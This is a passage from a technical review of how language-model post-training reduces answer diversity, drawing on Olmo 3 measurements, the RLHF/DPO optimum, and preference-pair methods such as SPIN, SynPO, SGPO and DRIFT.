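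The 15 tasks cover summarisation, code, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, stories, and questions on contested values. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each at a temperature of 0.6. They removed Think's written reasoning and measured only its final answers. Base's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, and the lower setting reduced the semantic diversity of Base's answers by 11%, so the comparison slightly understates how much diversity post-training removed.

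### Four measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures of diversity because two answers can express the same meaning in different words, or contradict each other while sharing most of their words. They calculated each measure per prompt and then averaged the results.

- SBERT diversity measures differences in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all 120 pairs of answers. A score of 0 means that all the vectors point the same way.
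- The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. It is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after dividing the matrix by 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score exactly 2.
- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures differences in wording. It counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all 16 answers and divides by the number expected from random text of the same length.
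- NLI diversity measures logical disagreement. A classifier estimates whether sentences from one answer imply or contradict those of another. The score is near 0 when answers imply each other, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

The Vendi Score uses the same vectors as SBERT diversity, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Its number of "effective answers" also doesn't show whether a set contains an obvious outlier that might serve as one side of a preference pair. Fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer, which is such an outlier, score 1.26. Sixteen answers that all differ slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between any two, score higher, at 1.37, even though none is an outlier.

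### Losses by stage

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of Base's SBERT diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in Base to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Since the lowest possible score is 1, post-training took the models two-thirds of the way to giving one answer 16 times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Think was down to 1.3. (The paper's abstract describes Think as collapsing more than Instruct overall, but its table has Think keeping slightly more.)

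In the Instruct row, the SFT stage started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, which had lost 62% of Base's diversity, and reduced that loss to 38%. Fine-tuning on broader data therefore restored some variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the number of different sources matters, because Think-SFT learned to imitate two related models whose answers cover a narrow range, while Instruct-SFT learned from a wider mixture. Instruct-SFT therefore had more variety than Think-SFT for DPO to remove.

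Some tasks differed greatly from the average. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63% of Base's diversity on a code-reasoning task but added 21% on GSM8K, where the RL stage then removed 37%. Both final models kept only 22% of Base's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, while Think kept 62% on geometry problems.

The answers became more alike in meaning but often not in wording. On story prompts, Think's SBERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. EAD counts word sequences across the whole set of answers, so repetition within a single answer also lowers the score, and some of the rise may only reflect less of that repetition. On GSM8K, both meaning and wording narrowed. NLI diversity generally fell less than SBERT diversity. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, although SBERT diversity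 had fallen sharply. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflect several points of view or inconsistency.

They also tested whether writing out its reasoning narrows Think's answers, by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block so that the model answered directly. They report that this restored no variety on any task, but in their measurements the final Think model's average SBERT diversity rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on the three summarisation tasks. It stayed at 0.12 on the other twelve tasks. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, an AI judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without it.

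### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

A model that stops making mistakes will score lower on diversity even if its correct answers remain as varied as before. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured SBERT diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. The last column below gives the fall among correct answers as a percentage of the fall among all answers, so 100% means the correct answers narrowed as much as the whole set, and 0% means the entire loss came from removing wrong answers.

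| Task | All answers, Base to final Instruct | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

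Karouzos and colleagues put the share for post-trained models as a group at 83% on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval. Their figure for MBPP is 38%, which is hard to reconcile with their measurements and may instead be the share due to wrong answers.

The correct-only measure includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. For a weak model, those are mostly the easy prompts, so the measure compares Base and Instruct on slightly different sets of prompts. This matters most on HumanEval, where Base solved very few problems.

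When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling more than once helps less. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised Base's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already 93% accurate, so it had little to gain. In a fairer comparison, between two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems, voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think without its reasoning, whose correct answers were about half as varied.

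The loss of variety also shows up in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct with one attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, but Instruct beat Think with 16 attempts, 98.2% to 95.7%.

### What a comparison of finished models cannot show

Olmo 3's developers built these checkpoints to be useful, and the Think and Instruct lines differ in several ways at once. Instruct's SFT data came from more models than Think's, but the two datasets also differed in format and subject, and SFT started from a different checkpoint in each line. Any of these differences could explain why Instruct-SFT was more varied. Testing whether the number of source models matters would require training Base twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two models and once with answers from many.

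DPO's small effect in the Think line may reflect mild training, or SFT may have left little variety to remove. RL-Zero's 93% does not establish that RL preserves variety, because these models also changed less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, close to Base's 56%. All the evidence comes from one model family at one size, with one training run per checkpoint.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran controlled experiments on a narrower question. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with answers that always favoured the same side of a cultural divide, such as individualism versus collectivism. They varied the amount of training and, for DPO and RLHF, the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction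 of the first pass through the data. DPO and RLHF also made the trained side dominant. Consistently training a model towards one kind of answer therefore narrows its responses. But because the training data were deliberately one-sided, these experiments don't show how much narrowing an ordinary preference dataset produces.

### Why optimisation narrows the output

The exact solution to the RLHF problem, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, predicts this effect. Leaving out the rescaling term, it is

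$$\text{new probability}\;\propto\;\text{old probability}\times e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}$$

For any two answers to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels, and the odds of the first against the second are multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The odds stay the same only if the rewards are equal. Even a small difference shifts them towards the answer with the higher reward, and a smaller β makes the shift larger.

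Suppose that a model gives two answers with equal probability, that one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, and that β is 0.1. The odds become e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. If training then continues with the original model as the reference, the odds stay there, because the optimum hasn't moved. In iterative training, developers often replace the reference with the latest model, and each round multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. Assuming that the rewards stay the same and each round reaches its optimum:

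| Round | Odds | Probability of the better answer | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 4% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

Five rounds with an updated reference have the same effect as one round with β divided by five. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. Four samples per prompt would include both answers 87.5% of the time at the start and less than 3% of the time after round 5.

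This can happen even when the better answer is only slightly better. Its reward advantage stayed at 0.1 throughout, and the reward could reflect a judge's slight preference for one phrasing.

### Majority preferences become near-certainties

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied the same formula to people who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the difference in reward that explains this split is log(p/(1 − p)). Substituting it into the formula gives

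$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training raises the raters' odds of preferring one answer over another to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that has no preference, the optimal model's odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, so it gives A 99.9999% of the time. With β at 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split among raters would make it give A 98% of the time.

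The formula would remove almost all diversity wherever rewards differ, but the trained models in these studies lost far less. DPO removed 4% of Base's diversity in the Think line and 23% in the Instruct line. The formula describes unlimited training on unlimited data, and developers stop long before that. It shows that training pushes diversity down and why small differences matter, but it can't predict how much diversity a particular run will lose.

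Some sharpening is also desirable. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement is probably error. A model that follows the majority more reliably than the raters did will correct many of these errors. But the formula treats careless clicks and sincere minority opinions the same way.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, in which one number controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its answers are. Their method sets the two separately. If 60% of the preferred solutions to math problems use one technique and 40% use another, ordinary training may produce a model that almost always tries the first, even on problems that only the second can solve.

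### When the reward is the model's own confidence

In the table of odds, the reward difference stayed at 0.1. When a model judges itself, its rewards can change along with its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a case in which they do so in the simplest possible way: the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it. The formula then becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

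Each round raises the model's existing preferences to a power. If the model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 11, and the odds go from 1.5:1 to about 86:1. The next round raises 86 to the eleventh power. A fixed reward would multiply the odds by the same factor each round, but here the factor grows because greater confidence produces a larger reward difference.

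The main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its favourite answer. Write y\* for the answer that the model after T rounds considers most probable, and n for the number of pairs per round. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

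The developer chooses δ, which sets how much doubt counts as failure. The constant c is the lowest probability of the favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ measures its smallest lead over the runner-up. κ₀ is large when the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. It appears only in B, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so this initial spread matters less each round. The remainder falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs.

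In this theorem, with δ = 0.05, a model succeeds on a prompt if its most likely answer has a probability above 0.95. Two samples will then be the same at least 90.25% of the time (0.95²). A model that succeeds on most prompts therefore produces very few pairs of differing answers.

The theorem holds whether the answer the model becomes certain of is true or false. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds do not fit any outside preference, and describes them as building internal consistency on which later learning can rest. But the reward in the later rounds is still the model's own log-probability, so nothing in the mathematics makes the most probable answer more likely to be true. Self-training of this kind can raise accuracy if the most probable answer is already right more often than a typical sample, as it often is when majority voting helps. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that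 invite common misconceptions, majority voting lowered the accuracy of nearly all the Olmo 3 models, and sharpening would probably do the same.

The bound is also too loose to be much use for long answers. If each token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, c can be no larger than the probability of the whole answer, about 7 in 10 billion. With γ and the omitted factors set to 1, the bound would stay above 100%, and so guarantee nothing, until each round had more than 500 billion pairs. If c were 0.1, as it might be for short final answers, about 4,000 pairs would be enough.

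### Whether the variety can be recovered by sampling

If post-training only hides variety, a different way of sampling might bring it back, but raising the temperature works badly. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, names and plots varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, found that even very aggressive sampling failed to produce diverse answers to open-ended questions.

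The same study compared answers from different models and found average similarities of 71% to 82%, with some long passages shared word for word. These percentages are hard to interpret without a human baseline, because answers to the same question always resemble each other somewhat. Still, they suggest that adding a second model to the pool may bring in less variety than one would hope.

Rewording the prompt looks more promising. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tried five alternative phrasings on 12 topics, with 50 answers per topic from each model. On average, all five increased the variety of the answers' vectors at every model size. The most effective phrasing, which asked the model to write as a poet, raised one measure of the variety pooled across models from 13.8 to 44.8. The study does not establish whether the answers were as good, which matters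 a great deal for preference pairs. An answer that is different because the prompt asked for a poet may lose to an ordinary one for reasons that teach the model nothing useful.

Prompts may also become less effective as training proceeds. Dierking and colleagues instructed their models to answer from the viewpoint that training had disfavoured. The models did so readily at first, but less and less reliably as training continued. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers matched the requested view. Briefly fine-tuning the model on that task restored much of the ability.

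### Does capability cost variety?

The Olmo 3 checkpoints mostly fit the *TSO* paper's view that better models give less diverse answers, except for an RL-Zero model with extra RL on code. That model solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on one attempt, compared with 1.6% for Base, yet its answers had slightly higher SBERT diversity (0.44 versus 0.41). Base solved 24% of MBPP, so its low HumanEval score may partly reflect badly formatted programs. Among correct programs alone, the RL-Zero model was less varied than Base.

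A stronger objection is that low diversity has no meaning without a baseline. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models with people. They used the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

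On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to the human level. Exact matches are rare in programming problems, so Skobelev and colleagues measured the structural similarity of the programs instead. The two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and the two Qwen models were more varied. The larger Qwen model was more uniform than humans on surveys but more varied on code, which is hard to explain by its general ability.

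They then fine-tuned all four models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio came within 10% of the human level. On code, the models also moved towards the human level, some from above and others from below. However, small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. The model that began closest to it on surveys reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before moving back towards it.

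SFT therefore pulls a model towards the variety of the data it imitates, which may come from a population of survey respondents or, as with Think, from two related models. It has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. The optimum of preference optimisation, by contrast, shifts probability towards the higher-reward answer even when the training data contain many good ones.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object to counting bad answers as variety, since random text is extremely diverse but useless. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 programming tasks, which describe an input but leave the program's purpose open. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without error and returns something, and two programs count as the same if their outputs always match. Their basic measure is the number of different valid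 programs divided by 32.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs, all different, and scores 10/32, or 31%. Another writes 30 valid programs with only 15 different behaviours and scores 15/32, or 47%. The second model's valid programs include many more duplicates, but it gives the user more working programs that differ from each other.

Shypula and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. On code, models trained with preference methods scored higher than SFT models when the score took validity into account, although their valid programs contained more duplicates. Most of the difference came from RL, and the improvement from DPO alone was small enough to be chance. On 100 creative-writing prompts, with an AI judge scoring both quality and similarity, DPO brought a clear gain. Larger models also tended to score higher than smaller ones, whereas a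 simple trade-off between capability and variety would predict the opposite.

The measure may overstate the diversity of the better models. The pairwise version that Shypula and colleagues adopted counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score 52%. A model can therefore raise its score just by going from mostly broken programs to half broken ones.

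A high score of this kind has limited value for preference training. Shypula and colleagues discard bad answers because users don't want them, but self-training needs some of those answers for the rejected side of its pairs. If 30 of a model's 32 programs are good, the model serves its users well, but the next round of training has only two clear failures to learn from.

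## Fixing one side of the pair: SPIN, SynPO and DRIFT

When a model rarely fails, a developer can still build preference pairs by taking one answer in each pair from another source and labelling each answer as chosen or rejected according to where it came from. SPIN takes every chosen answer from a fixed dataset. SynPO and SGPO replace these fixed answers with improved versions of the model's own. DRIFT takes every rejected answer from a log of replies that users disliked.

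### SPIN: the dataset's answer always wins

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, needs only the prompts and human answers of an ordinary SFT dataset. In each round, the current model π_t writes one answer y′ to each prompt. The human answer y becomes the chosen one and y′ the rejected one, and training minimises

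$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function ℓ can be any convex, decreasing function with a negative slope at zero. Chen and colleagues use ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which equals −log σ(z). With that choice, the loss is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and the previous round's model as the reference.

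### Why learning stops

When the model's distribution over answers exactly matches the human one, the pair with a chosen and b rejected occurs as often as the reverse, for any two answers a and b. If training produces a margin m in favour of a, the first pair contributes ℓ(m) to the loss and the reversed pair contributes ℓ(−m). Because ℓ is convex, ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is at least 2ℓ(0), so no margin gives a lower loss than a margin of zero. The current model already has a margin of zero on every pair, so training leaves it unchanged.

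At this point, every prompt still yields a pair, and the two answers can look quite different. But the label is now random, so the updates cancel out on average.

Chen and colleagues also prove a converse result that if the two distributions differ, the human distribution has a lower loss than the current model for a small enough λ, so the model can still improve. Both results assume that the network can represent the human distribution.

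At the start of a round, SPIN's expected first step is an SFT step on the human answers, scaled by λ/2. The rejected answers contribute nothing on average because they are the model's own samples, and the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, since the probabilities must sum to one. The two methods diverge later in the round, as SPIN gives less weight to pairs the model already separates.

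This shared human target also limits how good the model can become. When the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, SPIN marks it as rejected and makes it less probable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target has this limit, and suggest a changing one as future work.

They also derive what a round would do if training ran to its optimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

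They read this as a natural convergence to the human distribution, but the formula converges only if λ is above 0.5. For any two answers, each round multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds and the dataset's by 1 − 1/λ. One round removes the whole difference when λ is 1 and leaves 80% of it when λ is 5. When λ is 0.1, the factor is −9, so if the humans favour two answers equally and the model favours the first by 2 to 1, the next model would favour the second by 512 to 1. The round after that would overshoot further. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for three of their four rounds, so their runs probably stayed stable because each round stopped well short of its optimum.

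### Results by round

The starting model was a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations. SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from the same set. The average below covers six benchmarks, including the three shown separately. Most of the six are multiple-choice.

| | Six-benchmark average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
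| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not reported |

A further pass of SFT on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.23, so SPIN improved the model using data on which more SFT no longer helped. SPIN also beat DPO, which reached 61.31 after training on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

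The gains may have shrunk because the model was approaching the theoretical stopping point or because of the training settings. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value after round 2 and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for round 4, and both changes make the updates smaller. The model could still improve with other data, since DPO on the GPT-4 pairs after round 4 raised the average to 64.05.

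OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat answers that this experiment labeled "human", so training on them could at best match the quality of a 2023 chat model.

### Why SPIN fell behind self-rewarding

In their work on temporal self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 5.96% to 5.28% after one round and 4.72% after two. They also tried a variant called SPIN-Fair, which samples several answers and rejects the one with the lowest score. The highest win rate from any SPIN variant was 7.20%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding.

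These results may differ from the original ones partly because Chen and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice benchmarks. The choice of tests can't explain the whole difference, though, because the MT-Bench score rose in their runs but fell from 4.81 to 4.68 in the first round here.

The fixed answers seem a more likely cause. They came from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from various models with scores from GPT-4. The starting model had already been trained to imitate 5,000 answers from the same pool, so matching the rest would not have improved it much. Self-rewarding has no fixed answers to match, so its model can keep moving towards answers its judge scores highly. SPIN's model may also have learned superficial signs of who wrote an answer, because any feature that separates the two sources lowers the loss, even if it is unrelated to quality.

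If the fixed answers are the problem, SPIN should do the most damage to models that already write better ones. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this prediction. They applied SPIN to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a finished chat model, using UltraFeedback's preferred answers as the chosen ones. The model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, fell from 48.66 to 35.10 after one round and 25.93 after two.

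### DNPO: relabelled pairs and trainable noise

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, measured how often SPIN's labels are wrong. They ran SPIN on the same 7-billion-parameter starting model as Chen and colleagues and had GPT-4o-mini score both answers in each pair. In every round, about 30% of the model's answers scored at least as high as the dataset's. One prompt asked for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The dataset's answer was a refusal, while the model made up a full review of a blouse.

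They also found that the pairs hardly changed between rounds. After round 1, the log-probabilities of each new batch of answers had almost the same distribution as those of the previous batch. This distribution was still far from that of the dataset's answers, so the run had stalled before reaching the stopping point in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

The DNPO method makes two changes. The first is to score both answers with a stronger model and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, regardless of its source. This corrects many labels, but it brings back the outside judge that SPIN avoids.

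The second change adds random noise to the reference model's outputs on the rejected answer, without changing the text of the pair. The noise is meant to lower the reference model's probability for the rejected answer, which raises that answer's implicit reward, narrows the margin and gives the pair more weight in the gradient. A small extra layer learns how much noise to add. Training adjusts this layer to narrow the margin and the language model to widen it.

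Yang and colleagues argue that SPIN stalls because the margin between its two answers is large from the start, which leaves little gradient. The margin is large in raw log-probabilities, but the DPO loss gives every pair a weight of one half at the start of a round, and the noise can at most double that weight. The noise could matter more later in the round, once the weights have fallen.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a model trained using DNPO with both changes on 20,000 UltraChat prompts had a win rate against the baseline 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. This kind of noise may help a model learn more from the pairs it has, but it doesn't directly make the next round's answers more varied.

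### SynPO: a second model that rewrites the answers

Chosen answers can also improve along with the model. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, train a copy of the model as an "improver", which takes a prompt and a draft answer and writes a better one. Their method, SynPO, begins with 18,000 seed prompts and answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Before the first round, they train another copy to write prompts from keywords. Each round then has five steps:

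1. The current model answers the seed prompts.
2. SFT trains a copy of the initial model to turn these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the improver.
3. The prompt writer produces 50,000 new prompts, each from three keywords found in a paragraph of web text.
4. The current model answers the new prompts and the improver rewrites its answers. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen one, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one.
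5. A scoring model discards pairs with a small quality gap, and preference training restarts from the initial model on all the pairs collected so far.

The rejected answers come from the initial model, as in temporal self-rewarding. They are on-policy because training restarts from that model each time. The training loss is SimPO, which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

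| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SynPO | 6.6% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B, self-rewarding | 6.6% | 19.5% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SynPO | 5.4% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding | 5.4% | 20.1% | 21.7% | 22.4% | 24.8% |

SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's 18,000 seed answers, without any preference training, raised Llama 3 to 20.1%, achieving more than half of SynPO's total gain. The self-rewarding runs began with SFT on the same answers, which explains their early lead. AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the opponent, so it may favour models that have learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo.

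Dong and colleagues also tested a setup very close to one round of SPIN, with GPT-4 Turbo's seed answers as chosen and the initial model's as rejected. It reached only 11.6%. SFT on the seed answers followed by preference training reached 24.6%, and a second pass over the same pairs lowered this to 22.4%. The remaining gap to 32.1% is the best evidence that the rewritten answers and new prompts improve the result.

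SynPO still uses a reward model in step 5. For Mistral it was PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, and for Llama 3 it was ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The choice may have affected accuracy on GSM8K, which over four rounds rose from 51.9% to 55.7% for Llama 3 but fell from 34.7% to 31.1% for Mistral, with a low of 25.3% in round 3. Dong and colleagues suspect that PairRM let too many wrong answers through.

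### SGPO: one model for answering and rewriting

In SynPO, the improver and the model whose answers it improves are separate networks. *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) merges them into one, so the chosen answers are closer to what the model could have written by itself.

They first had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite about 7,000 of the initial model's answers. They showed it a good reference answer but told it to change as little as possible and not to exceed the reference in quality. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 Turbo judged such rewrites better than the original answers 87% of the time and better than the reference answers 50.5% of the time. SFT on the rewrites and on answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch taught the model to improve a draft. The model then answered about 60,000 new prompts and rewrote each answer with a reference answer in view. DPO trained it to prefer the rewrites.

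| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| SPIN | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs | 14.3% | 9.2% |
| SGPO, one round | 20.6% | 25.2% |
| SGPO, two rounds | 22.4% | 23.6% |

The second round reused the improver without retraining it. Raw win rates rose by 8.3 points for Llama 3 and 4.6 for Qwen, but Qwen's length-controlled rate fell, so longer answers probably account for much of this gain.

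One comparison varied only the chosen answers, with the merged Llama 3 model's own answers as the rejected ones. The length-controlled win rate was 15.0% with the reference answers and 20.6% with the rewrites. This supports the idea that a model learns more from a modest improvement on its own draft than from a good answer from elsewhere.

The case for merging the two networks is weaker. When the improver was separate, Qwen reached only 6.6% or 11.6%, depending on the improver's training data. Lee and colleagues attribute the merged model's higher score to rewrites that fit the current model better. But merging also trains the answering model on more than 11,000 GPT-4 Turbo outputs, which it never sees when the improver is separate. Lee and colleagues do not report how the merged model scores before DPO, so its advantage may come partly from imitation, as in SynPO.

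### DRIFT: fixed failures and fresh answers

SPIN and its successors depend on a supply of good answers. A company that runs a chatbot has more evidence of bad ones, because users who dislike a reply often complain or ask again. *DRIFT*, published in October 2025, uses the disliked replies as the rejected answers.

The data come from WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 inferred the users' reactions from their messages, and found dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. The model first trains with DPO on 491 pairs in which a user disliked one reply and was satisfied by the next. Each round then works as follows:

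1. The disliked reply becomes the rejected answer.
2. The current model writes one new reply, with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve in view. This becomes the chosen answer.
3. DPO trains the model for one pass over about 11,000 such pairs.

| | Start | After the 491 pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildBench | 48.66 | 49.11 | 50.61 | 51.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, WildBench | 55.08 | 54.93 | 57.27 | 58.30 |
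| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 39.7% | 42.1% | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 43.6% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

The WildBench gains come from the DRIFT rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate after two rounds was about the same as after training on the 491 initial pairs. WildBench takes its questions from the same collection of conversations as the training data, which may help, and the 14-billion-parameter model's answers on it grew 22% longer. Two rounds of SPIN, using about 4,000 replies that had satisfied users as the chosen answers, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score to 37.86.

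In a longer run, DRIFT peaked at 52.47 in round 4 and fell to 51.22 in round 5. Wang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers per prompt from each method's model and mapped them in two dimensions. DRIFT's answers covered more of the high-reward region than those of SPIN or iterative DPO. This is only modest evidence of greater diversity, because a two-dimensional map discards most of the differences between answers.

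### What makes the fresh answer better?

Nothing in the procedure checks that the new reply improves on the disliked one. The complaint in the prompt seems to provide little assurance of this, since removing it and the instruction to improve barely changed the results. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model still reached 51.04 on WildBench after two rounds.

A simpler explanation is that the current model is better than the one that wrote the disliked replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scores 30.0 on WildBench, well below Qwen2.5 7B before any of this training. If many of the disliked replies came from models of that level, most fresh answers would be better even without the users' complaints. Feedback from real users also seems unnecessary. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 59.27 when UltraFeedback's rejected answers replaced the disliked replies, slightly higher than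 with WildFeedback.

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that training improves the model, but they assume much of what needs proving. They assume that the fresh answer is better by a fixed amount on some share of pairs, however small, and that learning from those pairs raises true quality on average. They then leave out the remaining pairs, which is valid only if those pairs do no harm overall, and the paper does not assume this.

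Another DRIFT result is that the gradients of individual pairs stay large on average. This alone does not distinguish DRIFT from SPIN, because SPIN's individual gradients can also be large at its stopping point, where they cancel out. DRIFT's gradients would cancel if the model wrote replies just like the disliked ones, but training pushes it away from them.

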